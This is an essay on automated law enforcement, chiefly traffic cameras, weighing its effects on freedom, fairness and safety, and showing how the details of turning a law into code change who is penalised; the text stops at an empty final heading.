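# Automated Legal Governance and Its Risks to Individual Freedom

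## What automated enforcement is and which freedoms are at stake

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect, rule on, penalise or prevent violations of law, with little or no human judgment in each case. Speed cameras and red-light cameras are familiar examples. Others are cars that start only for a sober driver and the filters that online platforms use to block illegal uploads. Supporters expect machines to enforce the law more cheaply and consistently than people do. Critics fear rigid rules, constant observation and the loss of the leeway that human enforcement has always left.

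Much of the disagreement is about which part of the work a machine does. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) splits the process into three stages. Surveillance includes anything that reveals a possible violation, from a witness's report to a radar gun. Analysis identifies a suspect, determines guilt or innocence, and sets the sentence if the suspect is guilty. Action carries out the sentence, from posting a ticket to locking someone up. A city can automate any one of these stages and leave the others to people, as it does when it gives a patrol officer a radar gun.

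Automating one stage can create pressure to automate another. Cheap surveillance turns up more suspected violations than people can analyse, which makes it tempting to automate the analysis too. Custers (2023) notes in *The right to break the law* that police often switch off licence-plate readers instead, because they cannot follow up all the hits.

### One ticket, from sensor to court

Richmond, Virginia, began running red-light cameras in February 2026. The Code of Virginia section *Use of violation monitoring systems to enforce traffic light signals* sets out what happens at each step.

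City staff choose the intersection for a red-light camera based on its accident rate and how hard it is for officers to catch violators there. Engineers check the timing of the signal, whose yellow phase must last at least three seconds. The system then runs automatically, using sensors near the stop line that work with the traffic light. Once the light has been red for at least half a second, the system photographs any car that drives through, at least once before it enters the intersection and at least once after.

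A person can still stop a ticket at the analysis stage. The private company that runs the cameras may look up the car's registered owner, but a law-enforcement officer employed by the city has to inspect the images and swear to a certificate. The certificate then counts as proof unless someone rebuts it. The statute also presumes that the owner was driving.

How much this review matters depends on the reviewer. Hartzog and colleagues quote a journalist's account of Steve Silva, an officer in Modesto, California, who rejected about 20 percent of the cases the camera company sent. Silva rejected cases when the picture was poor, a large vehicle hid the line, the call was too close, or the driver could not be identified. The last reason mostly does not apply in Virginia, where the owner is presumed to be the driver. Reviewing some 40 cases a day took Silva a few hours. Moomaw (2026) reports in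 *In first few months, Richmond's red-light cameras caught 18,137 vehicles* that the city's first four cameras produced 10,340 citations and 7,797 warnings in a little under three months. Once all four were issuing tickets, they produced roughly 250 citations a day. At Silva's pace, reviewing those citations would occupy two or three officers full time, and any cases they rejected would add to the work.

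At the action stage, the city mails the owner a summons with a penalty of at most $50, which stays off the driving record and does not affect insurance. If the city issues no summons within ten business days, it must delete the data. People become involved again at this stage. The owner has at least 30 business days to inspect the evidence, can rebut the presumption that they were driving with a sworn statement that someone else was, and can appeal a district court loss to a higher court.

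The American red-light camera, the stock example of automated enforcement, is only partly automated. *Red light running*, by Wen Hu, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that a police officer or an authorised civilian reviews every image as standard practice in the United States, where 351 communities ran such cameras in 2025. Custers, by contrast, describes speeding fines in many countries as completely or almost completely automated. Virginia is already reconsidering who reviews the images. *Chapter 963* (2026), an act of the Virginia General Assembly, amends the camera statute, and its title lists "proof of violation" alongside retired officers and technicians.

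### Penalties and prevention, rules and standards

Enforcement can penalize a violation afterward, as a ticket does, or prevent it. Custers and others call the preventive kind technoregulation, which includes speed bumps and software that stops drones from flying near airports. Some writers, including von Ungern-Sternberg (2025) in *Automated law enforcement*, use "automated enforcement" only for the preventive kind. The broader usage covers both, which is convenient but obscures how much they differ.

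*Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* (2026), by the legal philosopher Klaus Günther, contrasts a speed bump with a control module that holds the car to the limit. A driver can still choose to take the bump fast and risk damaging the suspension, but the module leaves the driver nothing to decide. Lawyers call such a device an impossibility structure. It would also remove most of the people from the Richmond example, since there would be no summons to check or contest. Stanford CIS (2010), a law-school centre on technology, points out that no offence is left for a court to review. On the other hand, nobody is fined for speeding, and nobody is hit by a speeding car.

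The other distinction is between two kinds of law, rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 50 km/h. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that to judgment. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they catch cases that their makers would have let go. A driver who edges past a red light to make way for an ambulance has broken the rule, and Hu lists this among the possible grounds for appealing a camera ticket. Under a standard, that driver would not need to appeal. But nobody would know exactly what is forbidden until an official decided, and making that decision gives the official more power.

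Automation has favoured rules because a programmer has to decide in advance how the system will respond to each situation. Hartzog and colleagues treat this as a basic feature of automation, which is still true of cameras but no longer of machines in general. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, already interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. Some scholars propose "microdirectives", commands that a machine generates for one person in one situation. Günther cites their example of a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a particular driver on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The lawmaker would write only a goal, which the machine would turn into a rule for the driver. Whether this gives people the best or the worst of both forms is disputed.

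### Why enforcement has always been partial

Drivers often run red lights. Before red-light cameras came to Fairfax, Virginia, observers at five busy intersections counted about one violation every 20 minutes at each, according to Hu. In a 2023 survey, 27 percent of American drivers admitted that in the previous 30 days they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. In places without cameras, almost none of these violations lead to a penalty. The most obvious reason is that no police force has enough officers to watch every intersection. Each case also costs money at every later step, from investigation to trial.

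A second reason is discretion, an official's power to choose whether, when and how to apply a law in a particular case. An officer with a radar gun has a private threshold above the posted limit and ignores drivers below it. Van Doren remarks in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* that anyone who drove at the 55 mph limit on a suburban Maryland motorway would risk being hit from behind.

Politics also limits enforcement, because voters seem to want laws to exist but do not always want them fully enforced. Cheap monitoring has not always led to nearly complete enforcement, so cost cannot be the only limit. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023), an American libertarian think tank, observes that cameras, satellites and automatic pollution monitors bring the cost of monitoring close to zero, yet policymakers frequently decline to adopt them or use them inconsistently. The number of American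 red-light camera programs has been falling since 2012, and Hu lists community opposition and money among the usual reasons.

In 1910 the American jurist Roscoe Pound described this gap as the difference between law in books and law in action. In Van Doren's example, the law in books sets the limit at 55, and the law in action is whatever speed the patrol lets pass. The gap lets officials show mercy, but it also lets them play favourites. It can do harm even when they behave well. Custers, who defends some room for breaking the law, accepts that if the gap grows too wide, people take the rules less seriously and can no longer tell what the law requires of them.

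Perfect enforcement is the extreme case in which the authorities detect and penalise every violation, or prevent it. Two legal scholars writing in 2008 are largely responsible for the term's place in this debate. In *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008), Christina Mulligan asked when to use technology for perfect enforcement and when to limit it. Her examples included red-light cameras and the music industry's automated searches for illegal copies. Jonathan Zittrain used the term in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008) and in a companion chapter, *Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet*.

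Zittrain was thinking of devices that stay connected to their makers after the sale. Whoever controls such a device can design it to prevent a violation, alter it later, or have it report on its owner. A Texas court, for example, ordered a satellite-television company to disable the recording function in boxes already in customers' homes, though an appeal put the order on hold. Until then, the law had what Zittrain called "flexible borders", and these devices would harden them.

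Nobody enforces traffic law perfectly. Virginia caps camera intersections at one for every 10,000 residents in most localities, so a Richmond driver faces nearly perfect enforcement at a few intersections and incomplete enforcement everywhere else. The difference matters because legislators wrote most existing laws expecting incomplete enforcement. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want to deliberately preserve some inefficiency in enforcement.

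### Three senses of freedom

Whether any of this threatens freedom depends on what the word means, and the literature uses it in at least three ways.

The simplest conception of freedom is non-interference, which means that people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want or penalises them for it. A car-park barrier that stays down interferes with the driver behind it. In this sense, all enforcement reduces the violator's freedom, and more enforcement reduces it further, though it may protect the freedom of others, such as a pedestrian whom the violator would have hit.

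Non-domination, by contrast, is freedom from being subject to another's uncontrolled power, even when that power is not used. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will but never has does not interfere with the tenant, yet the tenant still watches every word. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of this view, called republicanism (the tradition, not the American party). On Van Doren's motorway, an officer could lawfully stop nearly anyone, so drivers get home without a ticket only because officers let them. Some republicans therefore see a machine that treats every car alike as a gain in freedom. The obvious reply is that whoever sets up the machine may also hold uncontrolled power over drivers.

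Autonomy, the last of the three, is a person's capacity to govern their conduct by their own reasons, including the choice to obey. A driver who waits at a red light on an empty street because the law requires it is exercising autonomy. Zittrain argues that such choices vanish in a completely monitored and controlled environment, because one can no longer tell whether good behaviour expresses character or compulsion. Hartzog and colleagues add that a society forced to comply would no longer deserve to be called law-abiding.

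This argument is much stronger against prevention than against cameras. A driver facing a $50 ticket can still choose whether to obey, and people obeyed the law partly out of fear of the police long before enforcement was automated. Günther, who argues for autonomy at the greatest length, concedes that it would be hard to object to a device that keeps a drunk driver from starting the car, and treats the matter as one of degree. Günther's worry is that if enough devices make people comply, they may lose the habit of moral judgment, and with it the ability to criticise the law, but Günther offers no measurements to support this prediction.

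The same device can affect each kind of freedom differently. Richmond's cameras interfere with many more drivers than an occasional patrol car does, but they make drivers less dependent on an individual officer's favour. Drivers still decide whether to stop, though the cameras give them one more selfish reason to do so.

### The panopticon and the two worries

Observation can also change how people behave when no penalty follows. The standard image for this is the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century. Its cells formed a ring around a central tower and were lit so that an inspector in the tower could see into every cell, while no prisoner could see whether the inspector was there. One inspector could do the work of many, because prisoners who might be under observation at any moment would behave as though they always were. In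 *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault based a theory of modern power on this design. He considered it essential that prisoners know about the tower but can never verify whether anyone is watching, which leads them to police themselves. Foucault thought that schools, factories, barracks and hospitals worked on the same principle.

Surveillance is panoptic when people cannot tell whether they are being watched. Virginia's intersection cameras fit this description poorly, because the state requires conspicuous signs within 500 feet of the intersection and largely limits cities to using the pictures for the violation itself. Drivers can therefore know where the observation begins and roughly what it is for. Zittrain's example of a mobile phone whose microphone the authorities can switch on remotely is much closer to Bentham's panopticon, because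 the owner cannot tell when someone is listening.

Automated enforcement raises two worries. The first is inflexibility, where a machine applies the law to a case in which a sensible person would have made an exception, and nobody later in the process has the authority, time or information to correct the result. The second is panoptic observation, where people find it so hard to avoid detection, or to tell whether they are being watched, that they give up lawful conduct as well. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Either problem can occur without the other. A speed limiter that stores no data is completely rigid but observes nobody, while a camera network could be both lenient and panoptic if it recorded everyone and fined almost no one.

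## The case that automation makes people freer

Supporters usually defend automated enforcement because it is cheap and saves lives. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) go further in *Rule by Automation*, arguing that citizens become freer when machines take over decisions that officials used to make, and that anyone who understands freedom as non-domination should welcome the change. They define rule by automation as any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, including red-light cameras and software that decides on parole.

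### From discretion to domination

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. One person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally in the other's choices, even without using it.
2. Officials with discretion have such power over citizens.
3. The rule of law reduces that power, because officials who must follow published rules can no longer do as they please.
4. Some of the power survives, because laws cannot apply themselves. Somebody has to decide which law fits a case and what it requires.
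5. A machine can apply the law without discretion. Automation therefore removes domination that the rule of law leaves in place.

The first step in the argument is Philip Pettit's account of domination. The dominator has to be an agent, so a market may put pressure on people's choices without dominating them. The agent must have the power to interfere on purpose, which excludes storms and bad luck. That power must also be arbitrary, which for republican theorists means at least that nobody controls it, as nobody controls a landlord who can evict a tenant at will. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", power is controlled if people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, unlike a driver who calls a police officer "sir" and hopes for a warning.

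The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Sparks and Jayaram point out that a machine has no will of its own and decides like cases alike, and that nobody's fate depends on its mood or on having shown it enough respect. New York's speed cameras illustrate this. According to NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024), the department tickets only cars travelling more than 10 mph over the limit and fines every owner $50. The city's margin is public and applies to everybody, while a patrol officer can privately choose a margin and reduce it for a driver who seems rude.

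Sparks and Jayaram exclude highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will as remote from their concerns. That exclusion was reasonable in 2022 but is harder to justify now that AI agents of the kind Kolt describes exist. This doesn't affect the case of simpler machines such as speed cameras.

Some republicans defend discretion because it lets experts fit abstract laws to concrete cases. Sparks and Jayaram reply that this shows only that discretion can produce better decisions, but a person subject to a wise official is still subject to that official. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address the worry about inflexibility. A machine that frees a driver from an officer's will could still fine the driver for making way for an ambulance.

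### Pettit's four conditions

Pettit does not accept the second step, at least for a well-run state. On Pettit's account, an official's discretion dominates nobody if four conditions hold:

- People can contest the decision, and officials who abuse their power face punishment.
- People trust the official, and their trust is well placed by local standards.
- Citizens have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official.
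- Those laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept, or at least see as relevant.

Someone who gets an unwelcome decision under these conditions has merely had "tough luck", in Pettit's phrase.

Sparks and Jayaram answer with the American rule that lets police search people on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens adopted this standard on equal terms, for reasons they all accept, and set up a way to complain, the standard is so vague that the authorities would often defer to the officer. The person being searched would remain subject to the officer's will, however benevolent.

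This example does not quite refute Pettit, because a complaints procedure that routinely sides with the police hardly meets the first condition. The example better supports another point Sparks and Jayaram make, that the conditions are very hard to satisfy in practice, especially the one about trust.

Pettit could argue that officials' discretion is necessary, because without officials nobody would enforce the law and citizens would dominate one another, which is worse. Sparks and Jayaram respond that discretion is no longer necessary, since a machine can enforce the law instead. That is true of a speed limit, but much less clear for their own example, reasonable suspicion. Reasonable suspicion is a standard, so somebody would first have to turn it into rules or train a machine to recognise it.

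### Whose will the machine carries out

People design automated systems, set their thresholds and decide where to use them. If those people are not accountable to anyone, automation only extends their power. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) accept that freedom requires non-domination but warn that algorithmic systems can facilitate domination and exploit weaknesses in human agency.

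Sparks and Jayaram reply, drawing on the republican theorist Frank Lovett, that even when the powerful write rules to suit themselves, their subjects at least gain something, because they know what to expect and need not curry favour. For republicans who want more than this, Sparks and Jayaram hold the machine to the conditions Pettit sets for a law. The people's representatives, or those they delegate to, must adopt it, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must weigh only factors that all can accept. A bank's lending algorithm that meets none of these conditions simply encodes the bankers' interests.

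These are Pettit's conditions again, except that people no longer have to trust the official. That is a gain, since people in a city with thousands of officers would otherwise have to trust thousands of strangers, but it does not complete the rule of law. Citizens still need fair elections and working appeals, perhaps more than before, because a government that directs enforcement centrally needs fewer people to cooperate.

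Appeals pose a difficulty because a human judge brings discretion back. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that governments might automate appeals as well. They add that removing discretion from the first decision is worthwhile either way, since a decision that a judge later reverses still has consequences in the meantime. New York keeps people at both stages of its speed-camera cases. A technician checks every image, and administrative law judges heard 138,970 cases in 2023, clearing the owner in 14 percent and reducing the fine in another 7 percent.

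### Domination without a dominator

Dorothea Gädeke, a political philosopher whom Sparks and Jayaram discuss at length, denies that domination requires a dominating agent. She imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. The mugger could overpower men and women alike, but would face effective punishment for attacking a man. Gädeke concludes that the men are not dominated, because domination depends on the unequal standing that laws and institutions give people. The women have inferior standing whether or not a mugger is present.

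If Gädeke is right, taking an official's will out of a decision does not by itself make anyone freer, since a caste system run by computers would still be a caste system. Sparks and Jayaram concede that republicans who take this view have no special reason to favour automation. They turn to social equality instead, arguing that an official who interprets the law in bad faith claims a higher rank than the citizen. A machine may interpret the law badly, but it has no ends of its own and cannot be anyone's social superior. Replacing officials with machines therefore addresses the inequality between officials and citizens. It does much less about inequality among citizens, which a machine applying an unequal law would enforce more thoroughly than people do.

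The philosopher John Danaher uses the same idea of freedom to criticise government by algorithm, or "algocracy". In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he discusses Hoye and Monaghan's argument that traditional liberal theories struggle to explain why algocracy seems to threaten freedom, and that non-domination explains it better. Danaher himself claims that algorithms can dominate people in small, repeated ways. A single $50 ticket or blocked upload hardly matters, but a person who meets such decisions all day may end up arranging much of their life around systems that other people control.

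Under Sparks and Jayaram's framework, such decisions do not dominate anyone if people can contest them, but small penalties are seldom worth contesting. Owners contested fewer than 3 percent of New York's speed-camera tickets in 2023, and NYC DOT describes the rest as accepted. That may be largely right, since owners can contest a ticket online or by post, and most tickets are probably correct. But not everyone who leaves a ticket uncontested has accepted it. The Lab @ DC, a research team in the government of Washington, D.C., interviewed people in households that receive food assistance and heard that some residents leave envelopes with tickets unopened when they feel they cannot pay.

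### What people might lose when officials disappear

Sparks and Jayaram raise one more objection to their own argument. They suspect that anyone sentenced to prison by a machine would feel deeply uneasy, even if the sentence were perfectly just. This unease is hard to explain with republican theory, because the theory is mainly about removing bad relationships and has little about good ones.

The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that human judgment is valuable because judge and defendant could have been in each other's place. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. If a society picked children at random to be its rulers for life, rulers and ruled could also have been in each other's place, but nobody would call that society democratic.

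Sparks and Jayaram prefer a different explanation. A judge passes judgment on the defendant, but the defendant can also blame and resent the judge, who will feel it. This makes both of them vulnerable and gives citizens some influence over how officials treat them. People can criticise a machine, but there is no point in resenting it. Its designer is a poor substitute target, because the designer is far from the decision and can plead that nobody could have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters, remarking that society "isn't like a marriage".

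Dealing with a human official seems to matter a good deal for a prison sentence and very little for a speeding ticket. Many drivers would gladly do without a roadside stop, especially those the police stop most often.

### Deaths, injuries and repeat violations

The practical case for speed cameras rests on freedom as non-interference, especially the freedom of people whom speeding cars would otherwise hit. So it matters how many crashes the cameras prevent.

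New York runs by far the largest speed-camera program in the United States, with 2,277 cameras in 750 school zones and about 5.9 million tickets in 2023. NYC DOT compared deaths and injuries in the year before and the year after on streets where it installed cameras in 2022. Within a quarter mile of the new cameras, deaths and injuries fell by 3 percent, from 1,085 to 1,052. Farther away on the same streets, they rose by 11 percent, from 3,068 to 3,415. The city's headline figure of "14 percent fewer" is the difference between those two changes.

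The comparison probably overstates the cameras' effect somewhat. State law directs cameras to places with bad speed and crash records, and such places tend to improve after a bad year with or without a camera. The city also does not separate deaths from injuries here, so the figures cannot show how many lives the cameras saved.

A change in state law in August 2022 allowed a cleaner test by letting the city run its existing cameras overnight and at weekends. Over the following year, injuries during those hours fell by 7.6 percent at camera sites and rose by 1.4 percent at sites without cameras. Injuries at the camera sites rose by 3.7 percent in the daytime, when the cameras had already been running.

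*Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) gives the best estimate for the whole program. New York City installed 2,000 cameras at different times between 2014 and 2023, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison, meaning the change in crashes after a camera arrives minus the change over the same period where none has arrived. Over the seven months after installation, collisions fell by 30 percent and injuries by 16 percent. The Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *Automated Speed Cameras Improved Road Safety in NYC* lists the main limits: the data cover only school zones in one city, and only crashes reported to the police.

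Research elsewhere has found similar results, though the size of the effect varies widely. Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a systematic review from 2010, covers 35 studies. All 28 that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed, and fatal and serious crashes near the cameras fell by 11 to 44 percent. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best and declined to calculate an average. A later review of 51 studies, summarised in the College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, found an average of 19 percent fewer collisions and 21 percent fewer severe or fatal ones. It found no evidence that hidden cameras work better than visible ones, which suggests that a city can improve safety without hiding its cameras.

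Speed cameras change behaviour most in places where drivers know there is a camera. Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed*, pooled 13 studies and found that average speeds fell by 7.6 km/h. But they describe a widespread "kangaroo jump", in which drivers brake for the camera and speed up again after it, sometimes to above their original speed. This is less common where cameras are close together.

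Repeat violations are harder to interpret. In New York, 74 percent of the vehicles that received a speed-camera ticket in 2023 received only one or two. The city takes this as a sign that drivers learn quickly, though some of them may rarely pass a camera. Tickets per camera have fallen by 94 percent since 2014. The city equates this with a 94 percent fall in speeding, which goes too far because a driver with a covered or fake number plate can speed without getting a ticket. The city rejected 45 percent of camera events in 2023, up from about 10 percent when the program started, and attributes 65 percent of those rejections to plate fraud.

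A small group of drivers seems not to care about tickets. Nearly 12,000 vehicles received more than 20 tickets in 2023, and vehicles with that many in a year are five times as likely as an ordinary driver's vehicle to be in a crash that kills or severely injures someone. Their owners face the same flat fine as everyone else in New York, as they should under the argument from non-domination, but it does not stop them. The city now wants to fit such cars with speed limiters.

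### Whom the cameras and the police catch

Chicago provides the best test of whether cameras treat drivers more equally than officers do. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024), Xu, Smart and colleagues compared camera tickets and police stops with the people driving on each road, whereas earlier research had often used the people living nearby. They used phone locations from 46 million trips on one day in 2020 and, from 2019, around 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 camera tickets (University of Sydney, *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police*, 2024).

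| | Share of speed-camera tickets | Share of police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Black drivers, on roads where they are half of all drivers | 54% | 70% |
| White drivers, on roads where they are half of all drivers | just under 50% | under 20% |

If Black drivers were stopped more only because they drove worse, camera tickets should show a similar gap, but the gap is much smaller. This reasoning assumes that speeding and red-light violations follow the same racial pattern as other traffic offences. The two columns also measure race differently. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that officers record the driver's race, whereas for camera tickets the researchers had to infer it from the census tract of the owner's address. Nebiyou Tilahun, one of the researchers, does not know why Black drivers' share of camera tickets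 was slightly high, but mentions age as a possible factor.

A city's gain from cameras also depends on the police they replace. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* covers speeding stops in ten American cities and adjusts for how people drove. On average, police made more stops in areas with more non-White residents, but the pattern was strong in Mesa and reversed in Houston.

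Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, concludes from the Chicago results that cameras "don't have racial bias". But according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, the average household in a Black or Latino part of Chicago got about twice as many camera tickets as the average household in a white part. Streetsblog USA's *When Speed Cameras Are Racist* (2022) reports that majority-Black ZIP codes had 27 percent of the population but received 38 percent of speed-camera tickets, although the city had not concentrated the cameras there. The journalists attributed much of the difference to wide, highway-like roads in those neighbourhoods. The gap is large, though they knew only the racial make-up of each ZIP code, not the race of each driver.

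Both findings can be true because the studies asked different questions. Xu and colleagues asked whether the cameras ticket a road's drivers in proportion to who drives there, and they nearly do. ProPublica asked which neighbourhoods pay the fines, and that depends on how the city built its roads. People in some neighbourhoods end up worse off even though no official singles anyone out, which is close to Gädeke's point.

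The same fine also costs poor people more. A report on the Chicago cameras, summarised in the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, found that 46 percent of low-income residents' tickets incurred late fees, compared with 17 percent of upper-income residents'. The Chicago researchers did find that speed cameras reduced fatal and serious crashes by 15 percent. But CBS News' *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact* reports that the number of tickets a camera issued had little relationship to how much it improved safety, so some of the fines did little to make roads safer.

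New York's figures are more encouraging. The city found no relation between the number of cameras in a neighbourhood and its share of residents of colour, and half of all tickets go to vehicles registered outside the city. The city's car owners are also richer than average. In the Bronx, only 19 percent of households with incomes of $25,000 or less own a car. But the city's chart of cameras by income leaves out two of the wealthiest neighbourhoods, Tribeca and the Upper East Side, which have very few cameras.

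### What outsiders can check

Much of this evidence exists because cameras leave records, which supporters count as a further advantage. State law requires New York City to report where its cameras are, how many tickets each one issues, how the hearings end, and what the program costs and earns. Outsiders can use such records to find things the city was not looking for. Streetsblog NYC's *Super Speeders and Red Light Violators Are Less Likely to Get NYPD Tickets* (2026) matched camera records with police tickets and found that vehicles with 16 or more speed-camera violations were 43 percent more likely to have received a police ticket for an unlicensed driver.

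But machines sometimes leave a less useful record than police officers do. Chicago's police recorded the race of the drivers they stopped, and researchers could use the data because of an earlier freedom-of-information request. A speed camera that never photographs drivers protects their privacy but also makes bias harder to detect. Researchers also cannot tell from a log of tickets which cars the camera missed or whether the ticketing threshold was sensible.

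If a city publishes the code that issues its speeding tickets, an outsider can read that 36 mph in a 25 mph zone leads to a ticket and 35 does not. The outsider can also confirm that the program ignores the car owner's address, but must still trust that the radar is accurate and that the city runs the code it published.

Published code reveals much less when the program is a learned model, which gets its behaviour from training on examples. The code describes how to combine a huge set of numbers, but no line states the rule. Outsiders with access can still test the model on thousands of invented cases that differ in one detail, which no one can do with a police officer. These tests show how the model tends to decide, but not why it decided one person's case as it did, and the operator can make the results obsolete by retraining the model.

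This weakens Sparks and Jayaram's claim that designers can reliably confine a machine to acceptable factors. They can do so with a written rule, but leaving race out of a learned model may not be enough, because the model can infer it from other data. Xu and colleagues estimated drivers' race from an address, and a model could come to use addresses in the same way without anyone intending it. The risk is greatest for vague standards such as reasonable suspicion, where discretion is widest and the case for removing it is strongest. A model trained on past searches would reproduce the judgment of the officers who made them, and a person it flagged would have no officer to question about the reasons.

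## How law is turned into code, and where it becomes rigid

Programmers who turn a law into conventional software have to decide in advance how it applies to every case, whereas a police officer can work out what the law means as cases come up. They choose the text to encode, define its terms, set thresholds and provide for exceptions, then test and update the program. Each step involves choices about who gets penalised, and legislators may not know that programmers are making them.

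### Choosing the text and defining its terms

The programmer has to decide whether to encode the law in books or the law in action. On Van Doren's Maryland motorway, a program that enforced the posted 55 mph limit would ticket almost everyone, while one that enforced the speed patrols tolerate would apply a limit no legislature voted for. Choosing between them is a political decision, even when a contractor makes it by simply entering the posted limit.

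Tax law is relatively easy to encode because much of it is arithmetic. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language built for the French tax code. M++ code follows the law clause by clause, which makes it easier for a tax lawyer to compare the two. The language is also suited to mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. But such a proof cannot show that the specification is a correct interpretation of the statute. If a programmer misunderstands a clause, the specification may contain the same mistake, and the proof would not reveal it.

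Tax software also involves judgment. At a conference covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the law professor Harry Surden gave the example of TurboTax, an American program for preparing tax returns. It contains many decisions about what the law means, and the tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

The problem is worse where a law's text is unclear. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines the European Union's rules on driving and rest periods for truck and bus drivers. Devices called tachographs record when each vehicle moves, and software checks the records for violations. The software needs a rule for whether, for instance, a driver who moves the truck a few metres during a break has ended the break. The study found that the regulation is often unclear, so programmers rather than legislators decide what is legal.

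Involving lawyers may not produce a single answer either. In an ongoing experiment, *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, researchers ask experts in law and computer science to build a tool that tells ordinary people whether a statute applies to them. Preliminary results show that the experts' approaches vary considerably.

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by defining terms themselves. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) encoded the rules for places at publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. When a school has too many applicants, children get points for, among other things, living nearby or having a parent who works nearby. The regulation counts a home or workplace as nearby if it is in the same district as the school or, outside the city of Madrid, in the same municipality. A computer can check this instantly, but the definition is crude. A family across the street from a school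 may live outside its district, while another several kilometres away lives inside it. Still, the regional government chose this definition. If the regulation had said only "near", a programmer would have had to pick a distance.

### Fifty-two programmers and one drive

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Hartzog, Conti and two co-authors tested whether a rule as seemingly clear as a speed limit leaves programmers anything to decide. They took speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during a commute and added data on the speed limits. They then asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

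Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and had two weeks to write the code. The researchers told some of them to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent. They also gave some a detailed written specification checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer.

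*Strict-ish liability?*, an article on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, reports that programs using the same driving data issued anything from no speeding tickets to one for every reading above the limit. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the limit, never by more than 10 mph. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the group enforcing the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, while the group enforcing its intent issued one.

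Those two groups had different instructions, so the gap between them is weak evidence that programmers with the same instructions would disagree. The programmers were also students without legal training, and a camera company would be unlikely to sell a system that sent one commuter 498 tickets. But the experiment shows that "enforce the speed limit" is not yet a usable instruction. The researchers warned governments against outsourcing the coding, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide details that look minor. According to Robohub, the researchers also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

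Much of the difficulty comes from continuous measurement. An officer with a radar gun usually measures a car once, whereas a sensor in the car can measure it every second. Suppose two drivers spend eight minutes in a 55 mph zone. One holds a steady 64 mph. The other drifts, alternating 30 seconds at 56 mph with 30 seconds at 54. With one reading a second, the number of tickets depends on how the programmer counts:

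| Way of counting | Steady driver (64 mph) | Drifting driver (54–56 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading above 55 | 480 | 240 |
| One ticket per unbroken stretch above 55 | 1 | 8 |
| The same, joining stretches less than a minute apart | 1 | 1 |
| One ticket per unbroken stretch above 60 | 1 | 0 |

Counting readings makes the penalty depend on the equipment, since a sensor that took readings ten times as often would produce ten times as many tickets for the same driving. Counting stretches solves that problem but gives eight tickets to the drifting driver, who barely broke the limit, and one to the driver who was well over it. Joining nearby stretches corrects this, but somebody has to choose the one-minute gap, and could as easily have chosen five minutes or the whole trip. A tolerance of 5 mph lets the drifting driver off and makes 60 the real limit. The posted limit of 55 mph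 doesn't specify which of these methods to use.

A court can decide after the fact whether repeated speeding counts as one offence or several. Gorvins' *Speeding Offence*, a law firm's account of one of its own cases, describes a client who faced two speeding charges on the M6 motorway in England, one at 100 mph and one at 101. Separate penalties would have led to a six-month driving ban, but the firm persuaded the court that the two were "one continuous offence". A program needs a general rule before it issues its first ticket. The question may soon come up far more often, because phones can record a driver's speed for an entire trip and researchers are working on ways to enforce limits with them, as in *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026).

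Some tolerance is hard to avoid. Practical Ethics notes that the Prius exceeded the speed limit on hilly stretches even with its cruise control set to that speed. A program with no tolerance would therefore penalise a driver for the terrain. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to Hartzog and colleagues. Accountability depends on who sets the tolerance. Virginia's legislature wrote half a second into its statute, and New York publishes its 10 mph margin. A vendor could put the same numbers in a settings file, where voters would never see them.

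### Cases that nobody listed

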